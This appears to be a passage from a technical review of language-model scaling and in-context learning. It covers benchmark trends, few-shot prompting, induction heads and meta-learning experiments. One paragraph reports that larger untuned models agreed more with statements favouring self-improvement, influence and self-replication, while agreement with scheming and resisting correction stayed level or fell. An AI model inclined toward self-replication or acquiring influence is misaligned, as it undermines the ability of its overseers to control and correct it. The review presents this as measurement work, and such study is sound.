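- **Details of the task.** CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study but improved cleanly in another, which offered more answer choices and differed in other ways.
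- **Range of models.** BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in a study whose models had similar losses, and a clearer one in a study with a wider range.

The reversal on CoQA is a reason to be cautious about comparing training corpora by their loss. It doesn't mean that extra compute made either set of models worse.

Loss predicts task results much better when models are trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that such models have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Its own experiments suggest that poor tuning is another reason why trends look erratic. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the scaling law for loss was invisible when the researchers tried 4 combinations of training settings at each size, recognisable with 64, and accurate only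 with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

Held and colleagues attribute most of the erratic task results to prompt formats and metrics. They use compute to predict the loss on a task, then use that loss to predict accuracy. They looked for formats that gave smooth curves, so some of the smoothness may come from that selection. But the second step also worked on other developers' models that they had left out of the fit, which would be unlikely if the search alone had produced the smoothness.

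### What scale evens out and what it doesn't

Even a smooth average can hide differences between subjects or groups of users. Held and colleagues measured these by training 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, at matched budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. If the error on each group falls as a power of compute F, the ratio of two groups' errors does too:

E_group / E_baseline ∝ F^(β_baseline − β_group)

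The gap closes if the group's exponent β is larger than the baseline's, and widens if it is smaller.

| Comparison | As compute grows | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities against science and maths, on MMLU | Closes | From 21–29% behind to 4–12% behind over the whole range |
| Canadian against US English | Closes | 0.3–0.5% per tenfold increase |
| Singaporean against US English | Persists | 0–0.1% per tenfold increase |
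| Nigerian against US English | Widens | 0.3–0.8% per tenfold increase |
| Sri Lankan against US English | Widens | 0.5–0.9% per tenfold increase |

Loss fell for every variety of English, so the gaps widened because some varieties improved more slowly than others. Varieties with more English speakers online improved faster (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84 across ten varieties), presumably because the training text contains more text in those varieties. Making the model larger changed the gaps, but training a model of fixed size on more tokens left them almost unchanged.

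The team also tested how far models agreed with statements that reflect risky behaviour by AI systems. Larger models gave more probability to answers favouring self-improvement, influence and self-replication. The probability of answers associated with scheming or resisting correction stayed roughly level or fell. The models had no post-training, and the largest used about 1/6,000 of Chinchilla's compute, so the trends are weak evidence of how a current assistant would act.

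Scale can push two related behaviours in opposite directions. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a distracting sentence or word before a factual question raised a model's raw score (its logit) for a wrong answer. With a false statement, such as that the capital of Germany is Munich, the increase fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. With a random word, it rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Larger models were therefore better at resisting misinformation but more prone to repeating irrelevant words. A second model family showed the same pattern. Even at 13 billion parameters, the false statement still had a slightly larger effect than the random word. Both families are old and had no post-training, so current models may behave differently.

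### What score a given amount of compute can buy

Developers mostly want to know how well a model could do after the usual post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 5,000 models with existing scores and another 2,400 that the team tested, covering 2022 to March 2026. The team compared each model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model and, at each level of compute, looked for the score that only the top 2% of models exceed.

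Their fitting method, quantile regression, penalises a model that lies above the curve 49 times as heavily as one that lies equally far below it. The penalties balance when about 2% of the models are above. Using this boundary instead of the record score keeps one freak result from setting the curve. The curve itself is a sigmoid in z = log₁₀C:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

The curve starts from a floor y₀, climbs, and levels off at y₀ + L. The team required β to be zero or more, so the curve can't fall and its upward slope proves little. A better test is whether a curve fitted to one period's models also fits the next period's. The team ran this test on four consecutive periods ending in March 2025.

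| Benchmark | What it tests | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | From one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Moved somewhat, early on |
| BBH | Varied hard reasoning | 70% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in many subjects | 56% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition maths | 54% | Moved up |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |

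"Stable" here means the share of new models that fell under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Accounting for compute clearly improved the predictions, but not overwhelmingly. The average error in that share was 2.2 points for the sigmoid, which uses compute, and 3.6 points for a flat line that ignores it.

Models without post-training were near the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Post-training therefore seems to add little knowledge but greatly improve reasoning and instruction following.

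### Whether compute is losing its hold on performance

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether bigger is always better. She went further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance has become highly uncertain. The main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Dubach recounts in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker also found this pattern in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard.

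These comparisons rank models by parameter count rather than training compute, and Qwen3-1.7B took more compute to train than the far larger GPT-3. They also compare good small models with large ones that performed poorly for their size. Small models can beat larger ones even if the upper boundary is stable, because the boundary describes what the best recipes achieve and most models fall short of it.

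Zhang and colleagues tested the claim about size with a formula that lets the boundary depend on both parameter count and release date. For models with 13 billion parameters, the boundary rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Hooker is therefore right that parameter count is a bad guide when comparing models from different years. But larger models' advantage at a given date did not shrink. The coefficient on log size grew from 0.25 to 0.76 on MATH and from 0.00 to 0.47 on MMLU-Pro. The early values are less informative because scores were then so low that they could differ little between small and large models.

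These coefficients apply to the log-odds of the score, so their effect in percentage points depends on how close the score already is to 100%. If the formula's logarithm is natural, ten times the parameters would now raise the boundary from 94% to about 99% on MATH and from 52% to about 76% on MMLU-Pro. Small models already score close to the maximum on MATH, so the smaller gain there doesn't mean that size has stopped mattering.

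MMLU-Pro scores have risen a lot at a fixed model size, even though the highest scores reached with a given amount of training compute appear stable. This may be partly because developers now train models of a given size on far more tokens, which uses more compute. The stability test also compared neighbouring periods of a few months, so it could have missed slow drift.

The best support for Hooker's argument comes from mathematics, where the boundary did move at fixed compute. The compute figures cover only pretraining, so any gains from reinforcement learning or from imitating a stronger model look like progress without added compute. Training on similar problems may also have helped. Yet among the newer models, the boundary advanced mainly at high compute, with little sign of a general improvement at lower compute. If better methods were making compute less important, the larger gains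 would more likely appear at lower compute.

### Telling a finished test from a stalled model

When benchmark scores level off, the models may have stopped improving, or the test may be too easy to show further improvement. The curve looks the same either way. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and saturated only if those scores are also near the maximum possible.

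One study rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated, but its index can't distinguish models that are close to a perfect score from models that are tied well below it. The index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the statistical uncertainty, so it is close to 1 when the scores nearly tie. Because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, five models tied at 30% get the same rating as five tied at 99%.

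The count of 29 also depends on a convention about test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the uncertainty as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. For a 1,000-question test on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, their index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. If the calculation used all 1,000 questions, the index would be 0.0005, which counts as very low. When they used the full number of questions for each of the 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed similar but only 18% of the benchmarks kept the same category.

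Looking at the questions that models still fail is more informative. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, OpenAI found that many of the frequently failed tasks had checks that rejected working solutions, so scores could level off well below 100% even if the models kept improving. Giving the same models another test also helps. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that the five best coding models were within 1.3 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified but 9.1 points apart on a set of graduate-level science questions. The models were not equivalent, although only a harder coding test could show whether they still differed at coding.

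Sometimes we can't tell whether lower prediction error will improve results on a task until later models are tested. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models both scored at chance on Word in Context, well below the maximum score, but PaLM later scored above chance.

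## How learning from examples in the prompt changes with model size

Solved examples in the prompt helped GPT-3 on most tasks, and they often helped larger models more. This pattern made in-context learning the best-known evidence that scale can produce an ability nobody designed. On Word in Context, however, GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 32 examples.

Brown and colleagues measured how model size affects learning from examples in the prompt, using eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They trained each one on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text, so differences between the models come from size and the extra compute that size requires. They tested every model with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, a one-shot prompt added one solved example, and a few-shot prompt typically included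 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit in the model's 2,048-token context window.

Subtracting the zero-shot score from the few-shot score gives the benefit of the examples, here in percentage points:

| Task | 125M | 1.3B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 3.7 | 15.0 | 25.3 | 27.1 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | −20.7 | −6.6 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
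| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | −0.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| HellaSwag (best ending to a story) | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

On LAMBADA, the few-shot prompts used a fill-in-the-blank format, so the model had to infer from the examples that the answer was a single word. These prompts lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0% but raised GPT-3's from 76.2% to 86.4%. On HellaSwag, examples made almost no difference at any size. On TriviaQA, examples helped GPT-3 less than they helped the 13-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 already answered 64.3% of questions correctly without examples, compared with 41.8% for the smaller model, so larger models may need less help.

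Examples helped most on puzzles that the training text was unlikely to contain. In one, Brown and colleagues inserted a random symbol between the letters of a word and asked the model for the original word. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with an instruction alone, 45% after one example and 67% after 100. But models of every size almost always failed to restore words spelled backwards.

### What the scores measured

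Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger and machine-learning practitioner, called the GPT-3 paper disappointing in 2020, partly because the model's scores were modest. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older model about 500 times smaller, scored 69.0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Nostalgebraist also thought the curve of SuperGLUE score against number of examples looked nearly flat after the first example, while Brown and colleagues read it as steady improvement.

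Nostalgebraist also objected that nobody could tell what GPT-3 was learning from the examples. In the arithmetic tests, it saw 50 solved sums before each question. A model that already knows addition shouldn't need that many. If GPT-3 was instead working out what "+" meant from the examples, it had a remarkable general ability to learn formal systems. Nostalgebraist suggested testing this with invented operations in place of real arithmetic.

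Branwen took the same results as a sign that scaling was working. In a later post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, the same blogger, writing as nost (2021), quoted Branwen asking what another 30% cut in loss would bring, given how much meta-learning GPT-3 had already gained. nost replied that a few-shot score depends on two abilities: guessing which task the prompt calls for and doing that task. Suppose a small and a large model can both do a task 80% of the time once they have identified it, but the small one identifies it 40% of the time and the large one 90%. Their scores would be 32% and 72%, although neither is better at the task itself.

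Later evidence supported much of this. One user reworded the Word in Context prompt and closed about half of GPT-3's gap without any training. P-tuning, which nost also acknowledged, optimises the prompt by training and brought GPT-type models level with BERT models of similar size on SuperGLUE. Smaller models therefore already had some of the ability, but plain few-shot prompts had failed to bring it out. However, nost had also wrongly predicted that abstract reasoning would remain a weak point of larger models and that little would come of it.

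Branwen was right that larger models would keep improving, but they don't always benefit more from examples. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) asked five recent models to sort 200 news articles into four topics and scored them from 0 to 1. One example raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.53 to 0.86. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.91 without examples, 0.64 with two and 0.78 with eight. Two examples can show only two of the four topics, which may explain part of the drop. The study used one task and a fixed set of examples, so it can't show that examples usually hurt large models. The models had also been post-trained to follow instructions, so a request without examples may have been enough.

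### Recognising a task and learning a new one

Examples in a prompt can show a model which familiar task the user wants or teach it a new rule. Brown and colleagues expected GPT-3 to use examples in both ways. It must have learned to translate during pretraining, but it probably learned to unscramble words from the prompt.

Researchers can separate the two by changing the labels in the examples. Suppose the task is to mark film reviews as positive or negative. A model that only recognises the task and a model that relies entirely on the examples would respond differently:

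| Labels in the examples | Only recognises the task | Only learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High accuracy | High accuracy |
| Random, scored against the true labels | High accuracy | Chance |
| Exchanged, scored against the exchanged meanings | Far below chance | High accuracy |
| Made-up symbols | Chance | High accuracy |

Dwivedi and Soni recount that when Sewon Min and colleagues ran the random-label test in 2022, accuracy barely fell on several classification tasks. On those tasks, the models seem to have used the examples mainly to learn the format and the kind of input. But the result doesn't show that they couldn't learn a new rule, because a familiar task hardly requires it.

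Exchanged and made-up labels are a stricter test, but small models can improve at it with suitable training. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 57 million tokens of short exercises. Each exercise defined a label, term or rule and asked a question that could be answered only from the definition. On three datasets not included in the exercises, the model's accuracy with made-up labels was 17.6, 17.2 and 3.7 points higher than that of a model fine-tuned on the exercises' source documents. Its accuracy with exchanged labels was also higher on all three. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains held on two of the three. A model therefore doesn't need to be nearly as large as GPT-3 to follow an unfamiliar assignment of labels.

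### How a model copies from its prompt

Part of in-context learning depends on a simple mechanism called an induction head. Each layer of a Transformer has several attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Two of them can work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the model has read A B C D A and should predict B:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at each position copies in the identity of the token before it. The position that holds B now also records that A came just before.
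2. In a later layer, a second head at the final A looks for a position that records a preceding A. It finds the position holding B.
3. The second head copies B from there, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

The second head uses the first head's output, so this version needs at least two layers, but not a large model. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) note that induction heads usually appear only after many billions of tokens, well after the loss first levels off. Their smallest model, with 0.13 billion parameters, had three heads that showed this behaviour after only 2.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. They also cite an experiment in which removing a small share of induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks.

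Sabry and Belz tested whether extra training on copying improves in-context learning. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and trained others for the same number of steps with copying drills mixed in. Each drill was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start, a drill preceded about half of the text samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training.

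The drills made no clear difference on 14 standard benchmarks. At 1 billion parameters, the average score was 24.2 without them and 24.3 with the best type. On 19 tests of simple functions, such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did clearly better.

| | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, ordinary text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity, with drills | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |
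| Change in function score without the top induction heads, ordinary text only | −22.6% | −14.6% | −19.5% |
| Change in function score without the top induction heads, with drills | −4.9% | −10.3% | −14.5% |
| Change in function score without random heads, ordinary text only | +17.0% | −4.2% | −4.0% |

Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better. The models drilled on copying were worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss about 0.17 nats higher at the smallest size and 0.06 nats higher at the largest. This may have cancelled any benefit from the drilling.

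Exact copying also can't solve many few-shot tasks. If the prompt is "cat, CAT, dog, DOG, fish", the answer is FISH, which doesn't appear in the prompt. The model has to apply the relation between the earlier pairs to a new word, and repeating random tokens doesn't require this.

Sabry and Belz suggest that the drills produced redundant heads, since removing the top induction heads hurt the drilled models less than the ordinary ones. This is plausible, but the scores are noisy. Removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17%, nearly as large as the effect they were trying to explain. At 1 billion parameters, the drills also didn't produce more induction activity. Among the heads examined, 12 had a positive induction score in the ordinary model and 6 did in the drilled model.

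### Copying the nearest example or applying the rule

On an ordinary few-shot test, a model can often get the right answer either by copying from a similar example or by working out the rule. Yang and colleagues designed prompts in which the two methods give different answers. In one, made-up words show that "small" adds the ending -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. The prompt then gives three example combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". Applying the rule gives wug-or-nak, while copying the last ending from the nearest example gives wug-or-um. The endings and words change with every prompt, so memorised answers don't help.

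For each of 17 models, the team took the total probability the model gave to these two answers and calculated what share went to the copied answer. That share was at least 70% for six models, at most 30% for eight, and in between for three. The team also checked how often each model ranked the correct form first among all four possible combinations, where guessing would be right 25% of the time.

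| Family, smallest to largest model tested | Copied answer's share | Correct form ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 0.41B to 12B | 91% to 80% | 3% to 7% |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B | 58% to 16% | 11% to 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | 86% to 2% | 1% to 95% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B | 50% to 0% | 34% to 100% |

Size made a large difference in three of the families and very little in Pythia.

To see when models make the change, Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training. In each version, they blocked the model's attention to one part of the prompt and measured how the balance between the two answers shifted. Early in training, the ending in the nearest example had a larger effect than the requested value ("many" in this example), but this reversed between 336 and 630 billion tokens. The model ranked the correct form first more often than chance only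 after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and it wrote the form unaided 15% of the time only after about 3.6 trillion. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed the earlier change.

Other models didn't always follow this order. OLMo-2-13B switched back and forth, and in an older OLMo run the requested value took over permanently only after accuracy had passed chance. Of the 17 training runs the team followed, ten never reached above-chance accuracy.

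The team then tried to produce the change deliberately by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens. In one version, 3% of the text consisted of synthetic documents that defined endings and asked for combinations of them. After the first 50 million tokens, the share of copied answers fell from 82% to nearly zero, and the model wrote the correct form unaided 56% of the time. Real passages that only defined a term and later used it did not have this effect.

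Suppressing copying didn't work either. In a 360-million-parameter model, the team penalised the attention heads that favoured the copied answer. This shifted the balance between the copied and correct answers, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Training on synthetic documents taught it to do so, even when the documents showed every requested combination on another word. Practice at looking up and using definitions was enough, and the model didn't need practice at unseen combinations.

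### Size against training text

Yang and colleagues conclude that model size does not explain why some models copy and others apply the rule, since Pythia-12B copies and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B applies the rule. Their conclusion holds for parameter count but not for training compute. Training Pythia-12B on 300 billion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training Qwen3-1.7B took roughly 17 times as much compute.

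Models of similar size and compute give a fairer comparison. After 1.3 trillion tokens, Amber-7B still gave the copied answer 72% of the probability. Comma, a similar-sized model trained on about a trillion tokens of openly licensed text, ranked the correct form first on 87% of prompts. Comma passed chance after about 0.66 trillion tokens, OLMo-3-7B after 1.0 trillion and OLMo-2-7B after 1.8 trillion. Model size can't explain these differences. Training text may not fully explain them either, because the models also differ in tokenizers and training settings.

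In the GPT-3 experiment, the training text stayed the same, and a 1,400-fold increase in parameters turned examples in the prompt from a hindrance into a help on LAMBADA. In Pythia, about 30 times as many parameters barely changed the preference for copying, while a small amount of targeted text reversed it in a much smaller model. The most likely explanation is that training text largely determines which ways of using a prompt a model learns and how soon, while size and compute determine how well it uses them. The evidence doesn't support assigning a percentage of the gains to text and the rest to scale, because the benefit of size depends on the text.

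Training on targeted text has so far improved only narrow skills. Yang and colleagues used the synthetic documents to train add-on weights for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five then scored almost perfectly on the endings test, but they showed no overall gain on other tests of combining rules, and two got worse on one of them. The definition exercises that helped with made-up labels did not change performance on the endings test.

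## Small models trained to learn from examples on narrow task families

Language models gain the ability to learn from examples as a by-product of predicting text, so it is hard to tell what that ability requires. Researchers can isolate it by training a small model only to learn from examples.

Researchers usually train these models directly to learn from examples, an approach called meta-learning. They draw a new task at random for each training sequence, fill the sequence with solved examples, and train the model to predict the next answer. One sequence might contain 2 → 6, 5 → 15 and 4 → 12, and the next 2 → 9, 5 → 12 and 4 → 11. The weights can't store the answer for 2, because it changes from one sequence to the next, so the model can reduce its loss only by working out the rule from the examples.

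### Fitting a linear function

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, applied this design to linear functions. A task was a vector w of 20 random coefficients. The answer for an input x, a list of 20 random numbers, was the weighted sum w·x. Prompts had the form

x₁, w·x₁, x₂, w·x₂, …, x_query

and the model had to output w·x_query. It received the numbers directly and never saw any text. The network was a GPT-2-style Transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, about 1/18,000 of GPT-3's. It trained on 32 million prompts, each with a new w and at most 41 input-output pairs. If every input and every output counts as a token, training took at most 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a millionth of GPT-3's training compute.

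This problem has a known best solution. Each example is one linear equation in the 20 unknown coefficients, so 20 examples give

Xw = y

where the rows of X are the inputs and y holds the outputs. If no input is a combination of the others, X has an inverse and w = X⁻¹y. Random inputs of this kind meet the condition with probability 1. The outputs contain no noise, so 20 examples determine w exactly and further ones add nothing. With k examples, where k is less than 20, the equations determine only the part of w that lies in the k directions the inputs cover. The best guess for the rest is zero. On a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1, this leaves an expected error of 1 − k/20. Least squares, in the version that picks the smallest w consistent with the examples, achieves exactly that.

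The Transformer's error followed the same curve closely, at 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The model can't have done this by finding a similar task from its training, because even the best match among the 32 million training vectors would give an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues trained a model on only 10,000 different vectors, the best match would have given an error of 0.5, yet the model did nearly as well as before.

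They then changed the test prompts so that they no longer resembled the training prompts:

| Change to the test prompts | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Examples from one region of the input space, question from another | 0.004 |
| Coefficients multiplied by 3 | 0.028 |
| Inputs divided by 2 | 0.013 |
| Inputs multiplied by 2 | 0.043 |
| Inputs divided by 3 | 0.30 |
| Inputs multiplied by 3 | 0.58 |

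Least squares would have zero error in every row. The small error in the second row rules out simple averaging over the nearest examples. But rescaling the inputs, which would not affect the accuracy of least squares, greatly increased the model's error. The model had learned a procedure that matches least squares on numbers of the size it trained on, but not in general.

The team trained further models from scratch on harder task families. One learned decision trees with 16 possible outcomes and had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when it received only the signs of the inputs, which were all that determined the outcome. The Transformer's error was still lower, but it had been trained on a vast number of trees of exactly this kind, while XGBoost had only the examples from the tree it was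 fitting.

Larger models made smaller errors, often considerably smaller on prompts unlike those in training. The order of training problems also mattered. With 50 coefficients, the loss barely fell in 500,000 steps unless training began with five-coefficient problems and worked up.

### Gradient descent inside the layers

The layers of a network with fixed weights may fit the new function by carrying out gradient descent, the procedure developers use to train networks. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed that a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent.

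Take a linear predictor Wx that starts at W = 0. One step of gradient descent on its squared error over N examples, with step size η, gives

W = (η/N) Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ

so its prediction for the query becomes

(η/N) Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query)

Attention has almost the same form. The layer compares a "query" vector at the current token with a "key" vector at each earlier token, then adds up the earlier tokens' "value" vectors, weighted by how well each key matches the query. In linear attention, which leaves out the usual softmax normalisation, the weight is the dot product of key and query. If the key is xᵢ, the query is x_query and the value is ηyᵢ/N, the layer's output is exactly the gradient-descent prediction.

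This shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a linear attention layer on ten-dimensional regression and compared it with the layer they had built by hand. The two layers gave almost identical predictions and got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After a simple rescaling, a layer using the average of the trained and hand-built weights performed as well as either, which is good evidence that both layers used the same method.

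Trained models match gradient descent less closely as they become more realistic. Models with several linear attention layers outperformed the same number of plain gradient steps, and the team could reproduce them only by adding a correction that reshapes the inputs between steps and tuning its strength. When inputs and answers arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer model used its first layer to join each input to its answer, which left only one layer for a gradient step. The agreement was worse still with the softmax attention and normalisation layers of a standard Transformer. All the experiments used small models on simple problems without noise, and the team expected gradient descent to explain only part of in-context learning. One plain step is also much less accurate than least squares, so a model as accurate as Garg's must combine many steps or do something else.

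### What practice on related tasks adds

A model trained from scratch by gradient descent on the examples in a prompt learns only from those examples. A meta-learner should need fewer examples, because it can learn during training what all the tasks have in common. Magen and Vardi (2025) proved this for a simplified Transformer in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification*.

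Each of their tasks has two clouds of points in d dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ, and the model must say which cloud a new point belongs to. The centres change from task to task but always lie within the same k directions, which nobody tells the model. Its score for a new point is

((1/N) Σ yᵢxᵢ)ᵀ W x_query

where yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the cloud. The average in brackets estimates μ, and W is a matrix that the model learns in training. If W did nothing, this would be the single gradient step above, apart from a constant.

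Let R be the distance of each centre from the origin. A learner that has only the prompt needs at least on the order of d/R⁴ examples to reach a small error. After gradient descent on enough tasks, the simplified Transformer needs about k/R⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even a learner given the k directions in advance could not do much better. In the accompanying experiment, d was 500 and k was 30, which implies roughly 17 times fewer examples. The trained model performed nearly as well as a method given the right directions, and better than two methods that weren't.

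The proof suggests that W comes to resemble a projection that keeps the 30 shared directions and discards the other 470. This makes the model efficient but narrow. If W discarded those directions completely, the model could never learn a task whose centres differed only along them, however many examples it received. The result doesn't cover softmax attention or models with several layers.

Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026), in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers*, ran experiments on the same simplified model and found that dimension, signal strength and the examples in the prompt were all critical. Their test of task diversity is less informative because they drew new tasks at every training step, so even the setting with the fewest tasks per step could cover 50,000 tasks over a full run.

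### How many tasks it takes

A model trained on a limited set of tasks can memorise them and use the examples only to recognise which task it has been given. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured when models stop doing this. They generated M random vectors of eight coefficients, drew every training task from that set, and added noise to the answers.

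Two ideal methods served as benchmarks for the model. The first is given the M vectors and averages them, with more weight on those that fit the examples better. No method can beat this memoriser on the training tasks. The second is ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients. It is the best method for vectors drawn from the full range of possibilities.

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training depended on a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below it, training on more sequences from the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression and made it worse on new tasks, while above it the same training made the model better. A model below the threshold can therefore handle new tasks fairly well, as Garg's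 model did with 10,000 vectors, but more of the same training may make it worse at them.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 2^14 tasks at 8 coefficients to 2^16 at 32. This growth is slow compared with that of the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. A larger network also needed more tasks, probably because it can memorise more. The threshold for a network with 4 layers was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the threshold for one with 8 wider layers. Among the larger networks, though, extra width made no difference.

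In these experiments, the lowest possible loss on the training tasks required memorising them, and the models that generalised had a slightly higher loss than the ideal memoriser. This fits less well with Branwen's argument that a low enough loss would require general understanding than with Branwen's other suggestion, that general behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on a lot of varied data.

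Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, found similar boundaries with images. They made tasks out of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images with a random linear transformation and shuffling the ten labels. The model read a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image. Four outcomes were possible:

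| Outcome | Conditions | Examples help on training tasks | Examples help on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises answers | Few tasks | No | No |
| Recognises the task | More tasks | Yes | No |
| Learns from examples | At least 8,192 tasks, large enough model and batch | Yes | Yes |
| Gets stuck | Too many tasks for the batch size | Hardly | Hardly |

An ordinary network that saw one image at a time could fit more tasks only in proportion to its size. The Transformer was limited in the same way up to a certain size, but above that it could handle a seemingly unlimited number of tasks, so size mattered mainly as a minimum requirement.

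The last row of the table concerns a training problem. In one run, the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Training on more tasks lengthened this plateau, while using larger batches shortened it. The plateau disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues kept the labels in a fixed order for part of each batch, which gave the model something easy to memorise first. They suspect that language also contains easy parts that similarly help training.

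The skill carried over to other images, but less well the more they differed from the training images. After 99 examples, a model trained only on MNIST tasks labelled 74% of images correctly on new MNIST tasks, 62% on pictures of clothing and 53% on Japanese characters. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, it scored 19%, compared with 10% for guessing. Its score rose to about 45% when it received features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, so the general procedure transferred but needed outside knowledge about photographs.

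### When the model can store the answers instead

Text differs from these designs because most words keep roughly the same meaning from one document to the next, so storing meanings in the weights works well. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a model on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters followed by a ninth to label. Every character usually kept its label throughout training, so the model could either store labels in its weights or look for a match among the examples. To find out which it did, the researchers showed it two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random.

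Several features of the training data pushed the model towards using the examples:

- **Burstiness.** In a bursty sequence, the character in question appeared three times among the eight examples. Words in text cluster in a similar way, since an unusual name that occurs once in an article will often occur again. The larger the share of bursty sequences, the more the model relied on examples.
- **Many rare classes.** Going from 100 to 1,600 characters improved in-context learning, and going to 12,800 with rotated and flipped copies improved it further. Burstiness without a large number of classes was not enough.
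- **Changing meanings.** The model also relied more on examples when a character had several possible labels but kept one of them within each sequence.

These changes usually made the model worse at remembering labels, but a skewed class distribution let it both remember labels and learn from examples. In a Zipfian distribution, the frequency of the r-th most common class is proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, all classes were equally common and the model learned only from examples. With a large α, it memorised the few common classes and stopped using examples. Near α = 1, it memorised the common classes and still learned new ones from the prompt. Word frequencies in many languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

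The architecture mattered too. When Chan and colleagues replaced the Transformer with recurrent networks of the same depth, width and parameter count, none of them performed above chance, even after an extensive search over training settings. Kirsch's results suggest this was because the networks differed in working memory, despite having the same number of parameters. A recurrent network has to compress all its previous input into a fixed-size state, whereas a Transformer keeps vectors for every token in every layer. In Kirsch's experiments, architectures with the same amount of working memory performed similarly, even when their parameter counts were very different.

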